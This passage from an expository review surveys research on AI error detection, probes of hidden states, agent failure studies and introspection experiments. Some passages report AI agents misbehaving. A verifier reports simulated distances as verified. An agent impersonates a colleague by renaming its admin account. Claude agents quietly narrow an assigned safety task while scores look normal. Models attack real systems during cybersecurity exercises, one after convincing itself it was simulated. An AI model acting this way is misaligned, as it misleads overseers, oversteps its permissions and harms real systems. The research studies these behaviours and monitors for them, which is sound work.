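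The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict from these probabilities whether the final answer would be wrong. Some classifiers used only the opening of the trace, with lengths ranging from 128 to 2,048 tokens, and others used the whole trace. The opening should predict failure best if the model commits to a wrong path early, because the rest of the trace only adds noise, but the whole trace should work better if the uncertainty persists. The researchers compared the classifiers by the area under the precision–recall curve, a score of up to 1 that rewards catching more of the wrong answers with few false alarms.

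In 14 of 23 combinations of model and test set, the opening of a trace predicted failure better than the whole trace did, a pattern of early commitment. The researchers found persistent uncertainty in the other nine. GPT-OSS-20B showed both patterns, with persistent uncertainty on grade-school maths and early commitment on MATH-500.

The distinction is useful, but the evidence for it is thin. Thoria and colleagues classified a combination as committed only if its best opening beat the whole trace, so it means little that all 14 committed cases point in the predicted direction. Picking the best of up to six openings also favours the openings. Even so, their average advantage was only 0.013, and in most cases it was too small to be clear on its own. The openings stop at 2,048 tokens, so the method can't detect later commitments. The labels describe a model's failures on a whole test set, so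 a user can't identify the kind of failure in a particular trace from them.

If the distinction holds, a model is probably more likely to notice persistent uncertainty in time. Its doubts continue as it works, so it has many chances to stop or ask for help. It may not be able to tell whether it is wrong until late in the trace, but knowing that it is unsure could be enough before an irreversible action. If the accounts agent kept going back and forth between two readings of the invoice, it could ask someone before paying.

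An early commitment makes an error harder for the model to detect, because once it has settled on $84,200, its later checks are likely to treat that figure as correct. Signs of the error may be in the probabilities of the first few thousand tokens, which the surrounding software can record but the model does not normally receive as text. A monitor outside the model may therefore be more likely to catch this kind of failure early.

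Running the same task several times can reveal uncertainty that a single trace does not show. Thoria and colleagues had three models answer difficult science questions 15 times each. Agreement among the answers predicted failure much better than the token probabilities of one trace, scoring about 0.78 compared with 0.42, but it takes 15 times as much computation as a single run.

### Where errors enter agents' runs

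Agents have an advantage over models that solve maths problems, because tools and documents can supply evidence that contradicts a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines how often agents use such evidence in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions. Claude read each run in full and recorded where the earliest error that led to the failure occurred, what evidence contradicted it and how the agents responded.

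The errors typically occurred about 18% of the way through the run. In the 88 runs from the larger of the study's two collections, the gap between the error and the visible failure was typically about two-thirds of the run. In 42% of all 95 runs, an agent had adequate information but made a wrong decision. In 26%, an agent made something up, such as a fact or the result of a search it had not done. In another 11%, an agent misread or ignored something it had seen, as with the invoice. This last kind of error tended to take longer to surface (8.5 steps, compared with 5 for made-up information), but there were only ten such cases.

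| What happened in the 95 failed runs | Runs |
| --- | --- |
| Evidence before the failure contradicted the error | 68 |
| An agent acted on that evidence | 7 |
| An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem | 29 |
| The agents responded, usually with a new plan or a retry | 34 |
| The response fully removed the error | 0 |

In 41 of the 68 runs with contradicting evidence, an agent had the evidence in its input but never mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but continued anyway. For example, one verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Such reports can mislead a person who reads only the final summary.

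The zero in the last row is weak evidence about how well agents repair errors in general, because the collection contains only failed runs and so excludes any run that a repair saved. Agents in these runs did fix some other errors, as they did in the failed runs that Qi and colleagues studied. For comparison, it would help to know how often agents overlook contradicting evidence in successful runs, but the study did not include any.

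The labels may also be unreliable, because no person systematically checked Claude's work. Human annotators had earlier marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs. Claude's choice was within one step of theirs in 59% of these runs, but in only 45% of the longer ones. Some disagreement is expected, since Claude was looking for the earliest error rather than the decisive one. A content filter also ended 26 of the 58 runs in one part of the larger collection by stopping the agent in charge. In 25 of them, the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written, so self-checking could not have caught it.

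### Agents that repeat themselves or keep waiting

One of the systems in the study has a coordinating agent that keeps a progress record and looks for loops. It detected loops in a good share of the runs, but the new plans changed the next action and kept the false belief that had caused the loop, so the loop came back in another form. Overall, 23 of the 95 runs ended without an answer because the agents stalled, ran out of budget or were cut off. Claude judged that a rule for stopping stalled runs could have helped in 38 runs, but nobody has re-run them with such a rule.

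An agent can also stall without repeating a failed action. The study describes one such run, separate from the 95, in which an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and instead of looking Alex up, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent a different colleague a message addressed to Alex and waited. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. When the run ended after 22 minutes, the agent had not found the code or changed the account name back.

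Two of the agent's observations contained evidence of what had gone wrong. Waiting for a reply is reasonable on its own, so checking each new step might have found nothing wrong. The agent needed to check why no reply had come and reread the message it had sent.

### Failures that developers found late

The incidents that AI companies disclose involve newer models and real work. They show which failures can happen but not how often, because companies can disclose only the failures they eventually find, and they choose which of those to publish.

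Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report includes a run in which the agents recorded a problem but nobody read it at first. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, several Claude agents were working on a safety experiment and sharing a notebook. Their task was to find new kinds of training data that looked harmless but would make a model misbehave. One agent became uneasy about this, decided to refine known methods instead, and wrote the decision in the notebook. Other agents then did the same. The automated scores looked normal. Three days later, someone noticed that progress was slow and found the explanation in the notebook.

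The agents here had chosen to do only part of the task; they had not overlooked an error. The blogger thezvi (2026) argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if Claude refuses, it should do so openly, and suspects that the company's process was more at fault than the model's values. A record in a notebook helps oversight only if someone reads it, and the scores measured the data that the agents produced, not whether they were still doing the whole task.

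Anthropic took longer to find a group of failures in its cybersecurity evaluations, in which models attacked real systems during exercises that were meant to be simulated. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, notes in a letter to the company that the earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

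In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 considered whether to publish a software package. It correctly reasoned that doing so would be a real attack if its environment were real, but then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. When Anthropic later replayed the transcript with changes that made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. In some other incidents, models did try to stop the task.

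## Probe studies of error signals inside the network

If a model's hidden states differ between work that will succeed and work that will fail, outside software could detect the difference during the run, without waiting for the model to express doubt or describe its internal states. Researchers have trained probes to find out how early such a difference appears and whether detecting it can help prevent failures.

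### How a linear probe works

In the small open model Qwen2.5-3B, each hidden state is a list of 2,048 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant. The logistic function then turns the total into a probability:

p(error) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 2 gives 88% and −2 gives 12%. To train the probe, researchers collect hidden states from many traces, label each trace right or wrong, and adjust w and b until the probabilities fit the labels. The model itself doesn't change. With 2,048 numbers per state and only 100 traces, a linear probe can almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if they are random, so only its results on new problems are informative.

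If a probe does well on new problems, the hidden states contain the information, but the model may not use it, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes. For example, hard problems might produce different hidden states from easy ones, and a probe could then predict failure from difficulty alone. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the hidden states and see whether the model's output changes.

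Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues note in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) that a probe also can't supply evidence that is missing from the text. For example, once the misread invoice has dropped out of the context window, a probe can't recover the true figure.

### A signal that stated confidence misses

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-3B's hidden states at the end of 100 reasoning traces, then tested it on 200 other competition maths problems. The probe distinguished wrong traces from right ones with an AUROC of 0.95. Comparing five sampled answers gave 0.82, and asking the model to rate its confidence gave 0.67. The model's average rating was 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces and 4.87 for right ones.

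The error signal was already present after the first reasoning step. A probe on the hidden state at that point scored 0.79, while a classifier that used the words of the step scored 0.59. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their errors internally and conceal them.

The evidence doesn't fully support that claim. The hidden state after the first step also reflects the problem itself, which the text classifier did not see, so part of the gap may be due to problem difficulty. A word-frequency classifier is also a weak way to extract information from text. Subhnil and colleagues gave their classifier eleven features of the whole trace, such as how often the model backtracked, and it scored 0.77 to 0.78, compared with 0.81 for their probe.

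To control for problem difficulty, Yuan and colleagues sampled five traces for each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong traces on the same problem. Wrong traces still got higher error scores. But if the scores follow bell curves, the differences correspond to an AUROC of only about 0.65 to 0.69 in three models and 0.54 in Qwen2.5-14B. The comparisons used only the problems that a model got right on some attempts and wrong on others, which left between 13 and 24 problems per model.

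The 0.95 is also the best held-out result. On new problems, the probe scored 0.72 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.74 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.85 for a small reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Qwen2.5-14B has only a cross-validated score of 0.76, calculated by rotating which of the 100 training problems to hold out. The largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, had a cross-validated score of 0.98 but solved only 33% of the problems, compared with 62% for the 7B model. Yuan and colleagues suggest that larger models represent errors in a more orderly way. It may also be that many of the 72B model's answers were cut off or badly formatted, which a probe could easily detect.

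A separate table, based on 89 cases, lists the 3B model's full-trace AUROC as 0.80 rather than 0.95. The paper's claim that the first step captures 98% of full-trace performance relies on this lower figure.

### Four attempts to use the signal

Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal to improve the models' answers. In steering, they subtracted the hidden state's component along w, the direction the probe associates with error, after scaling that component by a chosen strength. In sampling, the probe picked the answer it rated least likely to be wrong from up to 12 samples. They also prompted the models to revise their answers. In patching, they took hidden states from a correct trace and put them into a new attempt at the same problem. The table gives accuracy before and after each change, except for sampling, where it compares a random pick with the probe's pick.

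| Attempt | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steering at the highest strength | 53% → 47% | 60% → 64% |
| Choosing among 12 samples | 56% → 62% | 72% → 70% |
| Revising every answer | 60% → 57% | 70% → 67% |
| Revising only the wrong answers | 60% → 61% | 70% → 71% |
| Patching, full replacement | 65% → 35% | 33% → 33% |
| Patching, half-and-half blend | 65% → 0% | 33% → 7% |

The revision results are the most informative. When the researchers used the true answers to choose which of the 3B model's answers to revise, the model gained one point, so on balance it fixed about one wrong answer in 40. A perfect probe would have done no better, because the model usually couldn't fix its wrong answers.

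Choosing among samples failed for a different reason. At least one of the 12 samples was right on 88% of problems for the 3B model and 91% for the 7B, so a perfect choice would have scored well above a majority vote, which reached 75% for both. A probe that mostly detects hard problems would score well across problems but help little in choosing between answers to the same problem. The small within-problem differences fit this explanation.

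The paper's title calls the signal "diagnostic, not causal", but the patching results don't establish that. Blending two sets of hidden states ruined the output, which shows that states from one trace don't fit into another, but not that the error signal plays no part in the reasoning. Subtracting the error direction on the same set of problems raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, although those percentages would fit a sample of only 15 problems, in which case the gain was two problems.

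Copying hidden states can work in other settings. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers copied single states from a reasoning trace into a run where the model had to answer immediately. On average, 17% of the states recovered the answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. However, those states may simply have contained the answer, and an answer is easier to transfer than better reasoning.

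A more controlled test of steering supports Yuan and colleagues' finding. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters to solve number puzzles, such as making 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75. A program can work out after every move whether the target is still reachable, so the labels are exact. Probes predicted the final outcome well, but steering along the directions they found gave no consistent benefit. One of the better settings fixed 5 of 256 answers and spoiled 3. Even a direction optimised to make right answers more likely didn't help reliably. Larger models may behave differently, but the result makes it less likely that Yuan and colleagues simply picked the wrong layer or steering strength.

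### Finding an error without predicting its effect

A probe might also detect an error that makes no difference to the result. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested this with 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps. They replaced one of the model's earlier answers with a wrong one, for example by adding 1, multiplying by 10 or using the wrong unit. They then tested whether the same probe could detect a planted error in the context, and whether it could predict that the error would spoil a final answer the model would otherwise have got right.

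The probe detected planted errors with an AUROC above 0.98 across four models, one of which was tested both with and without thinking. It scored at least 0.91 on each kind of error left out of its training. But it was no better than chance at predicting whether the answer would be spoiled, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53. The number of steps it flagged didn't predict the outcome either, contrary to a preregistered hypothesis.

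The models' output gave almost no sign of the errors. With thinking turned off, they never expressed doubt in the 258 traces examined for each model. When asked for a confidence score, they nearly always chose the lowest or highest score, and their answers were wrong about equally often at both. Goel and colleagues call this the knowing-saying gap. The word "knowing" overstates the result, since the probe shows only that the hidden states differ.

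The failure-prediction result is less certain than the detection result. The models solved less than a third of the problems even without a planted error, and the errors lowered accuracy by only 4 to 8 points in the versions without thinking, so there were few failures caused by the errors to predict. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on problems with errors fell from 27.9% without thinking to 1.2% with it, but the model averaged only about 90 tokens in thinking mode. That is very short for a reasoning model, so the drop may be due more to the set-up than to reasoning.

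Goel and colleagues also used the probe's alarms to trigger three kinds of repair, which they tested on 65 traces by Qwen2.5-3B. Telling the model to recheck its work changed no outcomes. Having it redo the suspect step corrected 21 wrong answers but made 16 right answers wrong. Sampling four continuations and keeping the one the probe rated least likely to contain an error corrected 4 and made 1 wrong, but took roughly ten times as much computation. When the model redid the step, the probe's alarm rate fell from nearly always to about a third of the time, without a matching gain in accuracy. Removing the error that the probe had detected therefore often didn't lead to the right answer.

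### The step at which a trace becomes unrecoverable

A warning is most useful before the model loses its chance to recover. To find when that happens, Subhnil and colleagues studied traces that Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B produced in thinking mode on about 36,000 hard maths problems. They stopped each wrong trace at many points and had the model continue from each point several times. The share of continuations that reached the right answer estimates the chance of success from that point.

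A trace's success rate can drop and later recover, so for each step the researchers took the highest success rate at that step or any later one. A trace becomes unrecoverable at the first step where this maximum is 10% or less. Some wrong traces are unrecoverable before any reasoning begins, which suggests the problem is too hard for the model. Others stay above 10% to the end, so another attempt from almost any step might have worked. The rest become unrecoverable partway through.

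The researchers trained a probe to predict whether the final answer was right. They counted a wrong trace as missed if the probe's estimate at the end of the trace was still at least a 50% chance of being right.

| Kind of wrong trace | Missed, 4B model | Missed, 8B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrecoverable from the start | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Unrecoverable from partway through | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Recoverable throughout | 49.0% | 46.6% |

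With this cutoff, the probe missed most of the traces that had gone irreversibly wrong, even though its probabilities were accurate on average across all traces. A cutoff that flagged more traces would catch more of these but also raise more false alarms. The results also depend on how the probe is trained. A different probe on the same hidden states, trained partly on the success rates of the continuations, rated traces that became unrecoverable partway as more likely to be wrong than those that stayed recoverable, the reverse of the pattern in the table.

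Finding the exact step was harder still. The researchers compared their probes with a rule that always picks the step a fixed fraction of the way through a trace, regardless of the trace's content. On the 4B model's traces, the rule came within two steps of the right one 46.9% of the time, and a probe trained for this purpose averaged 46.3%. The probe scored lower than the rule in all ten runs, although averaging several probes gave a small advantage in one version. On the 8B model's traces, the rule scored 50.3% and the only kind of probe tested scored at most 42.9%.

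The hidden states may still contain the location of the fatal step. Each label is based on 4 to 16 continuations per point, so some labels are probably wrong, and the software often read the hidden states from slightly too early in the trace. But the probe trained to find the step was given the whole trace, including everything after that step, so its task was easier than a live monitor's would be.

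Traces that became unrecoverable partway typically did so about 70% to 75% of the way through. Thinking traps and agents' errors often begin much earlier, which suggests that a model can sometimes still escape long after its first serious mistake. But in the last steps before a trace became unrecoverable, the best success rate was usually already low, so a warning at that stage would often come too late to help much.

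### Stopping early and choosing an answer

Probes have been more useful for recognising a right answer that already exists. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, divided reasoning traces at phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively", and trained probes to judge whether the intermediate answer in each part was correct. On maths problems, the probes usually scored well above 0.7, and one for a 32-billion-parameter model scored above 0.9 on AIME problems.

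The researchers then stopped an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model as soon as a probe gave its current answer at least an 85% chance of being right. This reduced the text by about 24%, while accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 88.2%. Stopping after a fixed number of answers, with about the same amount of text, gave an accuracy of only about 82.5%. Reading models' hidden states could therefore prevent some unnecessary re-checks.

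This is consistent with the failed repairs. Stopping early can save computation and keep the model from replacing a right answer with a wrong one, but it can't produce an answer that the model hasn't reached. Conditions were also favourable for stopping early, since 77% of the intermediate answers on these problems were right.

Probes trained on maths did worse on logic puzzles, scoring 0.56 to 0.63. Even a probe trained on the puzzles reached only 0.67. Nwadike and colleagues add that the public maths problems may have been in the models' training data, so a probe could be detecting memorised answers. They also criticise the limit of 10,000 tokens per problem. When they ran a similar 7-billion-parameter model on the 2025 AIME, 56.7% of its traces exceeded that limit, and long traces are most common on the hardest problems.

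### When detection helps without repair

Interrupting a good run can do harm just as reviewing a right answer can, so the break-even rule for reviews applies here too. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, write it in terms of r, the share of runs that would have failed but are rescued, and d, the share that would have succeeded but are ruined. Intervening raises the success rate only when

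failure rate > d / (r + d)

In a pilot with simulated household tasks, intervening rescued about 12% of the runs that would have failed (r) and broke about 56% of those that would have succeeded (d). Intervening could therefore help only if more than 82% of runs were failing. About 89% of them were, and in the full test the best method raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. On a question-answering test where another model normally succeeded 64% of the time, the same kind of intervention cut success to 38%. The intervention did this harm even though the warnings came from a separate language model that read the run's text and predicted failures accurately, with an overall AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks.

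The condition also implies that detection is enough when false alarms do little harm. If an alarm only pauses the accounts agent at step 119 while a person compares the payment with the invoice, it ruins almost no good runs, so d and the threshold are both near zero. The main drawback is the time the person spends checking. The probe still has to be sensitive enough to flag the payment, and it has to raise few enough false alarms that people keep reading the alarms.

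Stopping runs that a probe predicts will fail can also save computation. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used probes to abandon agent runs in a text-based crafting game and a simulated online shop. They set the alarm thresholds so that about 90% of the runs that would have succeeded could finish. This reduced the amount of generated text by 25% to 60%, depending on the game and the model. When they kept 95% of the successful runs, the largest reduction was 45%. The researchers did not test whether using the saved computation for new attempts would increase the number of successes.

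### Does the signal grow along a run?

In most of the maths studies, the signal grows stronger as the trace goes on. In Nwadike and colleagues' number puzzles, AUROC dipped slightly at first, then climbed to about 0.94 by the end. Zhang and colleagues found that a probe was about 65% accurate a tenth of the way towards an intermediate answer, 69% at the midpoint and 79% at the answer. Much of the improvement came just before the model wrote the answer. At that point a probe can use more of the finished work, but less time remains to act on its warning.

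The pattern isn't universal. Yuan and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-3B, the gap between the probe's average scores for right and wrong traces was widest at the first step, while in Qwen2.5-7B it grew from 0.11 to 0.38 over the trace. A large gap at the first step could mean that the model commits early to a bad approach, or that the probe is detecting the problem's difficulty.

These computations are short compared with many agent runs. The traces that Subhnil and colleagues studied were limited to 16,000 tokens, with at least 400 tokens per step, so none could have many more than 40 steps. The agents of Ruan and colleagues took at most 20 rounds, and how early the probe became accurate depended on the task and model. For Qwen-2.5-7B in the crafting game, the probe already had an AUROC of 0.86 after the first round. For Qwen3-1.7B in the shop, it rose from 0.59 after the first round to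 0.90 after the third. In both cases, the probes worked better than simple measures of the agents' behaviour, such as how many error messages they had received.

Many of these scores come from comparing runs on different tasks, which can make a monitor look much better than it is. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two coding tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run of the first task a 10% chance of failure and every run of the second a 90% chance has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, even though it uses no information from the runs themselves. Within either task its AUROC is 0.50, because it gives every attempt the same chance of failure.

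The researchers therefore compared successful and failed attempts by the same model at the same task. They tested hidden-state probes on coding runs from *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), in which two models each attempted 500 tasks ten times. Early in a run, monitors had a within-task AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.55, whether they used hidden states or the agent's behaviour. The signal improved later in the run and was stronger for weaker agents. With a fixed token budget, stopping runs early became worthwhile only at a within-task AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

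Ruan and colleagues trained and tested their probes on different tasks, so a probe could not score well by memorising particular tasks, but it could still do so by recognising hard ones. Their high first-round scores may therefore partly reflect task difficulty. A probe that detects difficulty can still save computation, because abandoning a task that nearly always fails is often sensible. It would be less useful for an agent that closes the same company's accounts every month, because the task hardly changes and a monitor has to pick out the month with the misread invoice. In the coding runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found little early evidence that would distinguish runs of the same task in this way.

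## Experiments on what models can report about their own processing

Probes read a network's hidden states from outside. If a model could report on those states itself, an agent about to make a payment at step 120 could warn that it had been unsure of the invoice at step 3. But models readily write such warnings whether or not they are based on those hidden states.

Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) describes a method that Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, found in 2025. He changed models' hidden states directly to test whether they could report on their own processing. The article also notes that philosophers and psychologists disagree about human introspection. Some link it closely to consciousness, while others think it is an illusion.

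### Four criteria

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) counts a model's description of its own state as introspective only if it meets four criteria.

The first criterion is accuracy, so the description must be true. The second, grounding, requires the description to depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer-based language model is accurate, but the description is probably not grounded, because the model probably learned the phrase in training. The third, internality, requires the state to influence the description inside the network, not through text the model has already written. A model fails this criterion if it concludes that it was thinking about the sea because it notices that its earlier text keeps mentioning the sea.

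The fourth criterion is metacognitive representation: the network must internally represent something about its own state before putting it into words. Suppose a researcher stimulates a network so that it tends to write "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model begins its answer with "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes the next word "love". The answer is accurate, grounded and internal, but the network need not have represented anything about itself. Lindsey has only indirect evidence on this criterion.

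A plausible self-description is not enough to meet any of the four criteria. Models learn from text full of people describing their thoughts, so they can produce a convincing description regardless of what their hidden states contain. To test for grounding, a researcher has to change the hidden state and see whether the report changes with it.

### Concept injection

Lindsey's method starts by finding a direction in the hidden states that corresponds to a concept, such as bread. The researcher gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records the hidden state just before the reply begins. The researcher then subtracts the average state for many other words, which leaves a list of numbers, v, that represents what is particular to bread.

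The model then reads that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half the trials. The researcher asks whether it detects one and what it is about. On injection trials, software changes the hidden state h at one layer to

h′ = h + αv

where α is the strength of the injection. The change starts just before the question and continues throughout the reply. On control trials, the software adds nothing. A trial succeeds only if the reply is coherent, reports an injected thought, names the right concept, and reports the detection before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes a model that finds itself writing about bread and works backwards.

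Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. Opus 4 did similarly well, and the other Claude models in public use generally did worse. None of these models reported an injection in 100 control trials. The 20% is probably slightly too high because Lindsey chose the layer and strength that worked best.

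The model usually did not report weak injections. Strong ones dominated its reply, as when it described a speck of dust instead of reporting a thought about dust. At intermediate strengths, the model sometimes denied an injection that was visibly affecting it. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it said it detected nothing and added that the ocean remained calm.

The same vectors did not increase yes answers to unrelated questions whose answer was no, which suggests that injection does not simply make a model say yes to everything. The instructions had a larger effect on the answers. When Lindsey asked only whether Opus 4.1 was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 replies gave any sign that the model had recognised the concept. This is a poor result for self-monitoring, because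 nobody tells an agent in an ordinary run to look for a disturbance.

Other researchers repeated the test on open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used 500 on Google's Gemma3-27B.

| Model | Source | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
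| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Lindsey | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | Lederman and Mahowald | 4–54%, depending on layer | 1–14% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Lederman and Mahowald | 4–32%, depending on layer | 1–13% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma3-27B | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma3-27B, before post-training | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | 40–42% | – | 42.3% |

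The studies used different injection layers and strengths, so the table can't be used to rank the models. The last row describes the network before post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It reported injections as often when there were none as when there were, so it could not detect them.

The absence of false alarms is less reassuring for long runs, because zero in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, a run with 200 checks would produce about six false alarms.

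### Words that the model did not choose

Lindsey also tested whether a model can tell its own words from words someone else inserted into its reply. The model read a sentence and had to reply with the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its reply with a random word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models typically called it an accident.

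The models could have recognized the planted reply as an accident by rereading, since "bread" is an odd response to an unrelated sentence. So Lindsey injected the bread vector while the model was processing the sentence, before the planted reply. Opus 4.1 then called the word an accident less often, and sometimes invented a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting the vector only after the planted reply had no such effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on what it had computed before the reply, which works somewhat like a record of what it was about to say. The effect was strongest when the vector was injected at a layer just past the middle of the network, so it probably relies on a different mechanism from the one that detects injected thoughts.

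This experiment is closer to self-checking than the first, because the model compares its output with an earlier state. That comparison could help an agent notice text that someone else had inserted into its replies, but it would not catch the wrong figure in the invoice, because the agent intended to write that figure.

### The circuit behind detection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces how Gemma3-27B detects a concept injected into its hidden states. The paper breaks these states down into features, which are patterns of activity that researchers can isolate and switch on or off. By default, a group of "gate" features in the later layers makes the model answer that it detects no injection. In the layers soon after the injection, "evidence carrier" features respond to the disturbance and suppress the gates. Larger disturbances produce stronger responses. Different concepts activate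 different carriers, but these act on a common set of gates. Naming the concept depends mostly on other mechanisms in later layers, so the model can detect an injection without being able to identify the concept.

Some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that makes the model say yes, which explains much of the effect but not all of it. The researchers tested this by injecting the difference between two concept vectors both forwards and backwards. If a single direction were responsible, at most one of the two injections could trigger a detection, but among pairs of easily detected concepts, both did so 23.3% of the time.

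The ability appears during post-training. The researchers tested OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model whose developers released copies from each stage of training. After the stage in which the model learns to imitate example answers, it reported injections 11.5 percentage points less often on injected trials than on controls. After the next stage, direct preference optimisation, it reported them 9.8 points more often on injected trials. This stage uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. When the researchers ran this kind of training themselves, the gap reached 14.4 points. Training only on the preferred answers did not produce the ability, and neither did training on shuffled pairs. The subject matter of the pairs made little difference, so the ability seems to be a by-product of learning to distinguish between answers.

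Post-training also seems to hide some of the ability, perhaps because it teaches models to deny having thoughts. Removing the direction in the hidden states that drives refusals raised Gemma3-27B's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the share of trials in which it named the concept from 4.6% to 24.1%. False alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. In another test, adding a single trained vector to the network's internal values raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts outside the training set, without adding false alarms.

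### Detecting a change in earlier text

In the main injection test, the disturbance continues while the model answers. Checking earlier work is harder, because the model has to use what remains of a finished computation. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. The researchers injected a concept while the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed an opening message and a fixed reply, then switched the injection off and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message. The text was the same with and without the injection, so the model could detect the difference only through the internal results that the software keeps in memory from earlier passes.

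The researchers measured the probability that the model gave to "yes" as its next word, rather than collecting written replies. This probability was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so a study of written replies would have found nothing. They then added a document to the opening message that explained how later passes can use earlier internal results and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one.

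The signal was much stronger inside the network. A technique called the logit lens converts the hidden state at any layer into next-word probabilities. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% a few layers before the end, but it fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in trials where their models denied any injection. Even when a model answers "no", the network may therefore contain information that outside software could read, as it does with a probe. The cause of the drop is uncertain, though the results on refusals suggest that post-training contributes.

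Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked the model which of nine listed concepts they had injected. In the best condition, a reading near the end of the network identified "programming" almost every time but never "cats" or "bread". Perfect identification would give 3.17 bits of information about the injected concept. The best condition gave 1.66 bits, and the condition with the informative document gave 1.05.

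The results depended heavily on the wording. Across 24 combinations of question and background text, average accuracy on injected and uninjected trials ranged from 50% (chance) to 84%. One of the best combinations asked vaguely whether any concept seemed salient and added meaningless filler text. With the informative document, the model was 70% accurate when the question described the injection correctly and 84% accurate when the question falsely claimed that the researchers had retrained the model. The model could apparently detect that something had changed but not what kind of change.

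The best prompt for one model can be the worst for another. The informative document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing. A user would have to test each model on known injections to find a suitable prompt.

### Access or inference?

Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect that something is odd without access to what it is. When Qwen3-235B reported an injected concept but named the wrong one, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time. Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3%. If detection gave the models access to the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, but they were mostly common, concrete words.

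Three further experiments support this. In the first, the researchers put the concept word itself into the model's earlier reply. At one layer, this raised correct naming from 6.1% to 23.8%, and at every layer it helped naming more than detection. In the second, they stopped the injection just before the model answered. Detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was in the middle and later layers. In the third, wrong guesses typically appeared about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones took between 15 and 43 words, depending on the layer. The model therefore seems to name the concept correctly mostly because the continuing injection pushes its text towards that concept.

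Detection was often quick, with the decision clear from the first word of many replies, which is encouraging for timing. But detecting a problem without identifying it would be of limited use to the accounts agent, which would know at step 119 that something was wrong and still have to search all its earlier work.

Some of the yes answers were also spurious. While injecting concepts, the researchers asked Qwen3-235B whether it could feel that it had hands, and at one setting it said yes 29% of the time. It said yes 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the same setting, it reported injected thoughts more often than it said yes to either of these questions, so a bias toward saying yes doesn't explain all of the detections. At many other layers, however, it was about as likely to report an injection in a different model, about which it had no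 evidence, as in itself.

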